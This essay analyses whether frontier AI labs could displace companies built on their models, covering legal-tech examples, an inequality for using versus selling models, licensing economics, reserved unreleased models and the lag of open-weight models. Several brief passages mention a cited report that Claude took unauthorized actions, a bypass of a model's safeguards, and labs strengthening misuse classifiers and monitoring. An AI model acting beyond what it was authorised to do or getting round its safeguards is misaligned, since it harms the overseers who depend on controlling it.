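# Could frontier AI labs displace the businesses built on their models, and what would stop them?

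## What do AI labs sell, and what would it mean for them to displace the businesses built on their models?

Frontier labs train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three sell access to their models, which other companies use to build products such as coding tools, customer-service agents and contract-review software. People in the industry call these companies the application layer. The labs now sell finished products too, so they can compete for customers with the companies that build on their models. Some writers expect the labs to go further by keeping their strongest models to themselves and using them to run businesses in other industries.

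Founders need to judge whether AI labs could displace them before they choose what to build. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held almost 90% of the enterprise market for models at the end of 2025, and each has terms that let it cut off developers who compete with it. Investors have backed both the labs and the businesses built on their models. They have put more than $1.5 billion into Harvey, a legal software company that runs on rented models (Ambrogi, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, 2026), and have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $900 billion each (Abramovitch, *How the AI Labs Make Profit*, May 2026).

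Whether they can displace the businesses built on their models is close to a matter of survival for the labs. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and they doubt that renting out models can earn it back. They also think competition authorities in the US and Britain have so far looked mostly at chips, datacentres and models, and too little at the products built on them.

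### The layers, and what a lab charges for

Narayanan and Kapur describe the industry as a stack. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the datacentres that house them and the models that run there. Above the models are products that people use directly, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Next comes business software in which the AI works inside a company's own records. At the top are AI agents that labs sell as "digital workers". Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. A product's layer depends on what the customer is buying, not on how the lab bills for it. A lab can charge by the token (a word or part of a word) for either raw model output or a digital worker.

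An AI lab's basic product, at the model layer, is access to its models through an application programming interface, or API. Another company's software sends text to the model, the model returns text, and the lab bills for the tokens in both directions. The buyer never holds a copy of the model and gets answers only as long as the lab agrees to supply them. It has to build everything else itself, including the user interface, the instructions to the model, the links to customers' files, the checks on the output and a sales team. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists three ways Anthropic sells its models: the API, with no minimum commitment; enterprise contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate; and subscriptions at $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier users.

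A first-party product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, is one that a lab builds on its own model and sells under its own name. It may use the same model as products built by the lab's customers, but the lab pays only the cost of running the model, while the customers pay the lab's price.

### One contract, three ways to buy the review

Suppose a supplier sends a company a contract, and the company's lawyers want to know which clauses differ from the company's usual terms and what to propose instead.

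A company's lawyer might use Harvey, whose software gathers the contract, related documents and the lawyer's stated preferences and passes them to a model. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this arrangement with OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which Harvey reached through the API. Harvey also builds on Anthropic's Claude. The company pays Harvey, Harvey pays the lab for tokens, the lab pays for computing, and some of that money ends up with chipmakers. If Harvey reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that company also takes a share. One commenter under *How the AI Labs Make Profit* assumed, for a rough estimate, that Anthropic keeps a gross margin of about 72% on computers it controls and about 30% on sales through the clouds.

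Or they might buy directly from the lab. In May 2026 Anthropic released twelve plugins, or add-ons, for legal work. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* describes one, Commercial Legal, that checks supplier agreements against a company's playbook (its written rules on which terms to accept) and escalates hard cases with a plain-language summary. A short interview at setup gives the plugin the playbook. Claude also works inside Microsoft Word, where it tracks its changes to the contract and explains them. The company pays Anthropic instead of Harvey, and Anthropic pays for the computing.

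The cost of this is harder to pin down. Anthropic's product lead told Artificial Lawyer, in *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, that the plugins are available to every paying Claude customer, and the cheapest plan was $20 a month. A large legal department would need more than that plan, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic was pushing enterprise clients toward paying by use. The plugin itself is open source. Damien Behan, who runs innovation and technology at the law firm Brodies, told the Law Gazette that Anthropic's earlier legal plugin was in effect a set of prompts. If so, Harvey cannot charge much for prompts. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, instead points to the help Harvey gives firms in adopting its software, which he says two thirds of the hundred largest US law firms use.

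The third way mixes the other two. The lawyer starts in Claude, which calls CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, to check the work against that company's legal databases. Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel on Anthropic's developer tools, so Anthropic supplies software for both products. The customer still needs CoCounsel, because the link gives no standalone access to Thomson Reuters' content, as Reuters' *Anthropic expands Claude's AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) quotes the company's chief technology officer as saying. The two companies did not disclose the financial terms, so it isn't publicly known who pays whom for the connection.

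This third arrangement looks the most favorable to the older vendors, but it may change the most. Lawyers used to reach the model through legal software. Now, as Artificial Lawyer observed, they could start in Claude, with the vendors' products feeding into it. Emerging Europe's *Claude for Legal arrives* adds that a team that spends months teaching a plugin its house rules is storing that knowledge with Anthropic, and will find it harder to leave.

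### Four outcomes

How far a lab goes into its customers' business can be set out as a scale with four points on it.

1. Supplier outcome: labs mainly sell access to models, and other companies own the products.
2. Rival-product outcome: labs sell their own products and go on selling the same models to competitors.
3. Reserved-model outcome: labs keep their best models for their own products and sell outsiders weaker ones.
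4. Operator outcome: labs use their models to run businesses in other sectors, such as a trading firm or a drug company.

The order is a simplification. A lab could start a drug company tomorrow and still sell its best model to anyone who asks.

Contract review has reached the rival-product outcome. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) took Anthropic's May release as a sign of "a great deal of appetite" to compete. After the February plugin, Behan thought Anthropic wanted to show off its model to legal software companies, which would be the supplier outcome. That reading was fair then but is harder to hold now. Anthropic's product lead called the May release "a better together story" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, and Harvey, Thomson Reuters and others did connect their products to Claude. Weinberg, whose company did so too,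 said he had expected for years to end up competing with the labs. Both accounts can be right, since in this outcome a lab earns money from its rivals.

Some recent events are hard to place on the scale. The investor Tunguz notes in *The Great Segmentation* that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, only through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies it trusts. That resembles the reserved-model outcome, in which a lab saves its best model for its own products, but Anthropic does supply this one to outsiders it approves. Tunguz also reports that OpenAI ended API access for Cursor, a coding tool, in November 2026 after SpaceX bought the company. OpenAI went on selling to its other customers.

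A lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI could be a rival in legal software, only a supplier in another sector, and an operator in finance, all at the same time. A law firm loses little if a competitor has an equally good AI contract reviewer. Abramovitch argues that trading is different because an edge shrinks as more firms share it, so he expects labs to trade for themselves.

### What counts as displacement

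A lab displaces a business when the lab's products, supply terms or operations cause that business to lose customers or margin, sell itself, or close. Lost customers are the easiest to see. Margin can shrink even as revenue grows if the business has to cut its prices to match the lab's or pay the lab more for the model. A sale counts as displacement only if the owners had no good way to continue independently, since many founders sell because the offer is generous.

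By these measures no lab has visibly displaced Harvey. In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic's first legal plugin, Harvey raised money at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and its co-founder reported annual recurring revenue above $400 million and more than 3,000 customers. These figures suggest that Harvey has not lost customers, but they don't measure its margin, which is where a company that rents its main input is most exposed. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) describes the labs as a landlord who "wants the business too". Smaller companies may fare worse, and Weinberg expected some consolidation at the lower end of the market.

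A company's share price can fall before AI displaces any of its business. When Anthropic released the February plugin, shares in RELX, Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer, three large publishers of legal and professional information, fell sharply. Investors had lowered their forecasts of these companies' future earnings, which they could do without any subscriber leaving. Brookings thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, since most law firms will not write their own critical software and will still want an outside vendor to check it. Three weeks after the plugin's release, Anthropic pushed further into the same industry with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp as partners and largely avoided another sell-off, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026).

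It is also not displacement when established firms use AI. The law firm Freshfields has given Claude to thousands of its lawyers. A partner at another firm, Quinn Emanuel, built a litigation platform on Claude with almost no programming experience. Some software vendor may well have missed a sale because the firm built its own platform, but Anthropic was only the supplier. If Thomson Reuters uses Claude to win business from Harvey, one application company is beating another.

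### How the worry grew

The fear that AI labs would displace businesses built on their models began with small products. In late 2023 OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users upload a PDF and ask questions about it. Some start-ups offered little else, so their main selling point became a feature of a ChatGPT subscription. "Wrapper" became the dismissive word for a thin layer of software around a rented model. More than two years later, Bloomberg Law still warned legal vendors in those terms in *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026).

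That same year, a leaked Google document argued that the labs had "no moat", meaning no lasting defence against competitors. In the short run this was good news for the companies that rent models, because it promised them cheap supply. But a lab that cannot earn much from its models has a reason to look for profit in products. Mihir Kshirsagar, of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made that connection in a January 2026 article that Brookings cites.

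By then Anthropic had already launched Claude Code, in February 2025, which put it in competition with Cursor, one of its best customers. That spring it also cut access to its models for Windsurf, another coding start-up, which OpenAI was about to buy. Bayesian Investor's *A Business Model for AI* (August 2025) predicted that labs would go further and stop relying on subscriptions, acting instead as incubators for new companies. Ordinary incubators run short of talented founders, but the post argued that if AIs do nearly all the work, a lab can start as many companies as its computing power allows.

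In 2026 the debate turned to whether labs would keep selling access to their best models. Abramovitch proposed in May that labs would keep those models in-house and make money with them directly. In June Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects (2026) that the labs' API businesses would decay over five to ten years. He expects labs to release their best models later to outside developers, partly to save scarce computing power for higher-margin uses and partly to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's outputs. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* then tied the choice to the size of a lab's lead. A lab far ahead of everyone can sell access at a high markup, a lab with a narrow lead may do best to withhold its model and build what competitors cannot, and labs that are level have to compete on products. The article concedes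 that withholding models would probably wreck the labs' API revenue just as they prepare to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying of such AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

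## When does a lab earn more by using a model than by selling access to it?

Altman may want to put the strongest AI in everyone's hands, but a lab that did so could be giving up money. Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, starts his argument for in-house use with the labs' finances. In May 2026 he guessed that OpenAI or Anthropic could raise perhaps one more round of $250 billion to $500 billion before investors demanded profits. He doubts that cutting costs will make them profitable, because a lab that spends less on research falls behind. He doesn't expect them to raise prices much either, because open-source competitors can catch up with a new model in six to twelve months and most buyers would accept a slightly weaker one to save money. He guesses that a lab can charge about 20% more for a better model.

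*Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that Anthropic is about to show that a lab can make a profit by selling models, but warns that labs may end up competing on price if progress slows.

Abramovitch's case for keeping a model depends on what traders call an edge, an advantage that lets a firm make profitable trades that others can't. Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million of trades a year can exploit the gap. A firm that alone knows about it makes $1 million. If a second firm finds out, competition might narrow the gap to 0.5%, leaving the two firms $500,000 to share. As more firms join, the gap shrinks toward zero. Abramovitch generalises this into a rule that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Ten firms would share a tenth of what one firm could have made, leaving each with a hundredth.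 A lab that sold the edge to all ten would take its cut from that smaller total.

The rule is probably too steep for AI models. It suits a single price gap that every informed firm can see, but firms that rent the same model bring their own data and ask it different questions, so they won't all make the same trades. The rule's direction still seems right for trading but wrong for most other uses. A thousand companies that use a model to write software for their own customers mostly don't use up each other's opportunities, so the total value grows as more of them have it.

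### Why shopping centres don't run the shops

A commenter under *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* asked why shopping centre owners lease out their units when they could run the shops themselves. Airports also lease space to coffee bars. AI labs might likewise earn more by selling access to their models than by using them to run businesses themselves.

Abramovitch replied that he wasn't claiming every business works like trading. The owner of a shopping centre is good at building and owning property, and it can take most of its tenants' profit as rent. It could open its own coffee bar and pay itself that rent, but plenty of others can make coffee, and most shops have thin margins or small markets. Trading has large margins, and an edge loses part of its value when it is shared.

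This is a good answer for trading, but most businesses that rent models are more like the coffee bar. They need staff, a reputation and patience with customers, and a lab can collect something like rent from them through the price of tokens. The commenter also asked what lasting business a lab could build if everyone else had the same ability within twelve months. Abramovitch thought the gap was closer to six months, and he says a short lead is a reason to expect little from selling models. But a short lead also gives a lab less time to use its advantage before others catch up.

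### A rough condition

The argument and the objection both fit into one inequality. It is a simplification, covering one ability over one year. Using a model beats selling access to it when

a·V(1) − F − L > s·V(n)

- V(n) is the yearly value of the ability when n firms hold it, so V(1) is its value to a single holder.
- s is the share of that value that a seller captures.
- a is the lab's skill as an operator compared with established firms, where 1 means equally good.
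- F is the yearly cost of entering the business.
- L is the sales that the lab loses elsewhere when customers leave, either because it withheld the model or because it now competes with them.

Here are two cases with invented numbers, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Trading | Software |
|---|---|---|
| V(1) | 10 | 10 |
| V(n) | 4, with 10 firms | 100, with 1,000 firms |
| s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
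| F | 1 | 2 |
| L | 0.5 | 5 |
| Using the model: a·V(1) − F − L | 3.5 | −2 |
| Selling access: s·V(n) | 0.8 | 20 |

In trading, the lab earns more by keeping the model, even though it is only half as good as an established firm. It would earn more by selling access if its skill fell below about 0.23 of an established firm's, or if keeping the model led other customers to take more than $3.2 billion of business elsewhere. That is about 7% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which a commenter on Abramovitch's essay put at $44 billion in May 2026. Better terms for selling would make little difference, since the lab would have to capture 88% of what the ten firms made before selling earned more.

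In software, skill makes little difference. Even a lab as good as the established firms would earn $3 billion by using the model itself, compared with $20 billion by selling access. A price war could reverse the result. If it cut the seller's share from 20% to 2%, selling access would bring in only $2 billion. L would also fall to about 0.5, because the lab would have been earning a tenth as much from the customers who left. Using the model would then earn 5 − 2 − 0.5, or $2.5 billion.

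However, a price war usually means that other labs are selling something just as good, so no lab holds the ability alone. A lab could still enter the software business as one competitor among many, but it would have little reason to stop selling access. This is the rival-product outcome. A price war would lead to the reserved-model outcome in software only if prices collapsed for last year's abilities while one lab kept a real advantage in the newest.

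### Could the lab just charge more?

A lab has no need to build its customers' products if it can collect their value through the price of tokens. This is a version of a long-standing argument in economics, the single-monopoly-profit argument. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) illustrates it with a games console. Games from competing makers make the console worth $100 to each buyer. If the console's owner took over the games market, the console would be worth only $70. Even if the owner made $20 per buyer from its own games, it would have to cut the console's price by $30, or sell fewer, and would lose overall. Taking over makes sense only if it adds value, for example because the owner makes better games.

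That $30 is close to L in the inequality, and s is the owner's power to charge for the console. The argument assumes a monopoly, which no lab has in models. Farrell and Weiser also describe eight exceptions that apply even to a monopolist, and several fit AI labs.

One way a lab could earn more by using its model than by selling access is price discrimination, which means charging customers different amounts according to what they would pay. A lab charges the same for a token whether it goes into a birthday poem or a merger agreement. Abramovitch thinks that some users would pay 10 to 100 times what they pay now, but that labs would struggle to identify them. A lab with its own legal product could charge lawyers what the merger agreement is worth to them.

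A lab might also enter a market to head off potential competition. Netscape's web browser ran on Microsoft's Windows and made it more useful, but Microsoft set out to undermine the browser because it could eventually have let other operating systems compete with Windows. Cursor may be in a similar position today. According to Abramovitch, it collects data on which code changes its users prefer and trains its own models on that data. A lab might want to enter Cursor's market to protect its model business, even if the coding product itself earned little.

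A third exception, Baxter's Law, applies when a regulator holds down the price of a company's core product. The company then has a reason to take its profit in a neighbouring market, as AT&T allegedly did by renting telephones to its own subscribers at inflated rates. Competition between labs could similarly hold down token prices, but a software company can usually switch to another lab, an option AT&T's subscribers did not have.

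Legal limits on closing a platform can also make a company reluctant to open it. In Farrell and Weiser's example, a platform owner could make $10 per customer by taking over the applications. If it left them to others, each customer would pay either $6 or $12 more for the platform, with equal odds. An owner free to change its mind would open the platform and close it again if the increase was only $6, making $11 on average. If the law stopped it from closing again, opening would bring in only $9 on average, so it would keep the platform closed. A lab that feared being forced to keep an API open might make the same calculation about its next model.

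### Why rivals sell what a monopolist would keep

V(1) in the inequality applies only if a lab can choose to be the only holder, which it usually can't because other labs have similar models and can sell them. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, studied this problem in industries where companies license technology to firms that then compete with them. Each new licence brings in a payment (the revenue effect) but lowers the licensing company's own profits by adding a competitor (rent dissipation).

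In the simplest version of the model, products are identical, there are no costs, and a licensor collects all of its licensee's profit. If a company with no competitors earns 100, licensing one other firm would reduce their combined profit to 89, so the company keeps the technology to itself. Two companies with rival technologies would each earn 44. If one of them grants a licence, it earns 50, including its licensee's profit, because part of the loss from the added competition falls on its rival, whose profit drops to 25. The rival then does better to grant a licence too, which leaves each company with 32. Both earn less than they did at the start, but neither would gain by being the only one to stop licensing.

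AI labs look more like the two companies than the monopolist. If one lab held back a model that was good at trading while another sold an equally good one, the first would miss out on sales and still lose most of its trading edge. Big Technology expects as many as five to seven labs at the frontier, which would make it harder for all of them to hold back their models. Arora and Fosfuri point out that technology owners would gain by colluding to limit licences.

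They also found that companies license more when their technologies produce similar goods. In the chemical industry, licensing was common for petrochemicals but limited for pharmaceuticals. This suggests that labs with interchangeable models will keep selling access to them, and that a lab is more likely to stop if its model becomes clearly different from its competitors' models.

Companies that don't make products also license more, since they have no product profits to lose to licensees. A lab without a trading desk has no trading profits to lose when it sells model access to trading firms, but once it opens a desk, each sale strengthens a competitor. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, an empirical paper on licensing, found that companies that licensed out valuable technology tended to gain market share more slowly, and that these companies asked for stronger payment terms to make up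 for it. This is only a correlation, and a company whose growth is already slowing may be more eager to license.

### What the lab doesn't have

The terms a and F depend on what a business needs besides the model. The economist David Teece gave the standard account in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), which explains why innovators often fail to profit from their inventions while imitators and customers do. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the money may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service.

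A later version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, uses EMI, a British company that made records and electronics, as its main example. EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the US in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both almost at once.

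Teece's advice depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on what kind of assets it needs. If copying is hard, the innovator has time to build or buy whatever it lacks. If the assets are ordinary and many firms can supply them, it can license the invention. The difficult case is an invention that is easy to copy and needs specialised assets that somebody else owns. An AI lab entering drug development without laboratories or clinical staff would be in that position if other AI labs soon had equally good models.

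Abramovitch thinks trading is easier. He says that a lab can hire for the skills it lacks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic probably already employ more former quantitative traders than any trading firm does. He estimates that in under a year a lab could be making $1 billion or more a year from trading, after all expenses. Finance has obstacles besides skills, and even if he is right about the skills, $1 billion is small compared with what the labs earn from models. The commenter who put Anthropic's revenue at $44 billion estimated its gross profit at about $22 billion.

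Teece also gives the example of Universal Oil Products, which did well by developing refining processes and licensing them to the oil industry. Petrochemical licensors often keep secret how they make the catalyst a process needs, so a plant that breaks its contract may lose its supply. An API gives a lab similar control, though model distillation weakens that control.

### What is the best way to sell information?

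Theory supports Abramovitch most strongly in trading, where economists have studied how someone with private information about a market should profit from it. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares two ways a monopolist can sell such information. In a direct sale, traders pay to see the information and invest on their own account. In an indirect sale, the owner uses the information to build a portfolio and sells shares in it. Direct sale can extract more money from buyers, but gives the seller less control over how they use the information. If the seller can charge only a fixed price per share, the better method depends on how much of the information market prices reveal. With more flexible pricing, indirect sale always earns more.

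For a lab, an indirect sale would mean opening a fund. The lab would keep the model, trade on its output and charge investors for a share of the returns. This is a form of the operator outcome, but other people would supply much of the capital.

Cespa's *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information* adds a reason to prefer trading to selling. An analyst who sells information that stays useful for a while competes with her own later sales, and so loses some control over how fast the information spreads. An insider who trades on it instead avoids this problem. The rest of the market does better with the analyst, because prices then contain more information and trades move them less.

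These results apply only loosely to AI labs. Admati and Pfleiderer's seller has no competitors and holds a signal about the value of an asset. A language model is more like a tool for finding signals, and two firms that rent it may find different ones. The theory fits best when a lab's model produces one specific forecast that no one else has, and much less well when the model is general and also reads contracts and writes code.

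### Selling the second-best model

So far the lab has had to choose between selling its best model and keeping it, but the reserved-model outcome mixes the two. *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (García and Sangiorgi, 2011) develops a similar idea for financial information. It finds that a seller does best either by selling very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or by selling the most precise information to a few. Selling to many is better when spreading risk among traders matters more than the competition between them.

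Abramovitch expects something like this. He writes that labs might still sell the public "2nd-best models" or ones without the intelligence needed to trade on earnings reports. Withholding one narrow ability would upset few other customers, so L would stay small.

In software the result is closer than the table suggests. Suppose the lab keeps its best model for its own products and sells access to a weaker one. If customers pay 20% more for the best model, as Abramovitch guesses, and selling it would bring in $20 billion, the weaker one brings in about $16.7 billion. The lab's own products earn 5 − 2, or $3 billion, before lost sales. Those lost sales (L) might be $1 billion instead of $5 billion, because fewer customers leave when they can still rent a decent model. The total is $18.7 billion, against $20 billion for selling the best model to everyone. If the lab's skill rose from 0.5 to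 0.7, reserving the best model would earn more, at $20.7 billion.

This makes the reserved-model outcome more plausible than a lab closing its API altogether. But the numbers chosen here favor that outcome. If buyers will pay only 20% more for the best model, the difference may be too small to give the lab's own products much of an advantage, and V(1) would be lower than 10.

### Every internal use takes up computing power

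The inequality leaves out the cost of computing power. If a lab has plenty of spare capacity, using its own model costs little more than the electricity. Otherwise, trading takes chips away from serving customers and running research experiments.

In May 2026 there was almost no spare computing power. The commenter who estimated Anthropic's profits thought the company had 1 to 1.5 gigawatts of computing power (measured by the electricity it draws) for its own services and research, at a cost of $12 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. He thought it was earning more than it could spend on computing, because almost nobody had capacity ready to rent at that scale. A deal with SpaceX added only about 0.3 gigawatts.

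A lab that diverts that capacity also gives up the profit it would have made by selling tokens. At a gross margin of 70%, close to what the same commenter assumed for Anthropic's own computers, $1 billion of computing would have produced tokens that sell for $3.3 billion, a gross profit of $2.3 billion. If the whole $1 billion entry cost in the trading case goes on computing, subtracting that lost profit reduces the gain from trading from $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion. That is still more than the $0.8 billion from selling, but not by much.

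Research competes with paying customers for the same chips. Labs build up research computing now to match the customers they expect next year, and the commenter thought Anthropic could move some of it to paying customers within weeks or months, as long as demand held up. A trading desk or a drug programme would have to earn more than the research or customer sales the lab gave up for it.

A shortage of chips discourages some internal uses more than others. Reading an earnings report takes few tokens, and a good trade on it could pay for them many times over, while building and supporting software for thousands of companies would use far more computing for each dollar earned. A lab short of chips would therefore have more reason to trade with a model it had withheld than to run a software business on it. The shortage also helps a lab that sells access, because customers pay more for tokens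 when they are scarce. If new datacentres catch up with demand, both effects fade, and the price of tokens becomes the larger consideration.

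## How far ahead are the models that labs keep to themselves, and how long does the lead last?

A lab gains little by keeping a model to itself unless its competitors lack one as good. Outsiders mostly notice the private lead, the gap between a lab's best internal model and the best model anyone can buy or download. A lab can widen that gap just by postponing a release. But its competitive advantage depends on whether a rival lab has an equally good model, released or not, and no lab controls that.

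### What is known about unreleased models

In early December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text, and of its internal scores for overall ability. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sold at the time. Anthropic had therefore had the August model for at least three months without releasing it, though it may never have meant to sell it.

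Two weeks earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar record, which also ended with an unreleased November model. Each company had a newer model than its customers could use, but this gave neither an edge over the other.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. A large lead in mathematics may not carry over to contract review, where a client may not notice the difference, or to trading, where the model may lack the useful facts.

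Earlier releases give a rough idea of how long customers wait. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous to sell to the public because of its hacking ability. In June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, so most customers waited about two months. OpenAI had found a potentially critical cybersecurity risk in its Astra model by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and the public was using GPT-6 Astra by October. Both waits start from the first public mention of the model, and staff may have had it for longer.

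### Why hold a model back?

The labs say they hold models back to prevent misuse. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic thought Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, was too great a cyber risk for general release and supplied it only to approved companies through Project Glasswing. OpenAI also gives some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. If a lab complies, its staff can use a new model for at least a month before its customers can.

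Then someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply. The company argued that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. An order like that makes a lab more cautious about releasing a model, but keeping a model in-house isn't safe either, since the order covered staff too.

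In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This pushed back some launches. Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause makes customers wait longer, while the training delay gives rival labs time to catch up. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. A lab that only wanted to exploit a model in private would have had little reason to limit its own use.

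A second motive for keeping a model private is fear of distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Fable's safeguards cover distillation attempts as well as hacking and biology, but a lab doesn't need to detect distillation if outsiders can't query the model.

The third motive is commercial. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (June 2026), Ben Thompson argues that labs need to own the product people use directly because they spend billions on models that competitors soon copy. He expects Anthropic to offer its models' abilities through products tailored to particular kinds of work, restrict the API, and give safety as the reason. That would be close to the reserved-model outcome. Thompson calls the fit between Anthropic's safety concerns and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", though he thinks its staff believe what they say.

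His best evidence is that Anthropic launched Fable with hidden safeguards that made it worse at helping people build frontier models, for example by designing training systems or AI chips. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack its safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models.

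Anthropic's own researchers use its new models to improve the next ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days before doing so. The limit on outsiders therefore doesn't bind the lab in the same way, although the launch document that Thompson quotes has no explicit exemption for products such as Claude Code. Few application companies build frontier models, so the rule doesn't affect most of them. But a lab that can weaken its model for chosen tasks could add more tasks, so a coding company that competes with Claude Code has reason to worry.

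Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Pausing a launch does reduce sales. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening after his essay. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

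Some people inside and outside the labs would go further than a pause. Mills reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and offer outsiders products for enterprise work, science and mathematics instead. Thompson predicted much the same arrangement, but the people proposing it here fear the models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that rents the model would lose access under either motive, but a lab worried only about misuse would release the model once its safeguards were good enough.

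### How far behind are the others?

The leading US labs are close together. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the October newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, which was about seven weeks old.

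More people have measured the lag of open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day each model's weights became public to the day a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from those with secret questions.

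| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 175 days at release, 177 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
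| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide for a business that wants to replace a rented model, because developers can train towards tests they have seen. All these figures count from the proprietary model's release, but Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores privately before then. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for two months before release, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months behind the internal version rather than two.

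Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lead means that when an open-weight model can handle an eight-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about 14 hours. Mozilla thinks either is good enough for work under eight hours, so the lead is worth most to customers with longer jobs. Mozilla also finds that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a single release can change trends like these.

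### How distillation shortens a lead

A lab that trains a model to fix software bugs has to learn which fixes work through many failed attempts. A competitor can send the finished model thousands of bugs, keep the answers that pass its tests, and train its own model on them, without repeating most of the failed attempts. The copy will be strongest on the kinds of task the competitor asked about, which may be one reason open models do better on well-known public benchmarks than on other tests.

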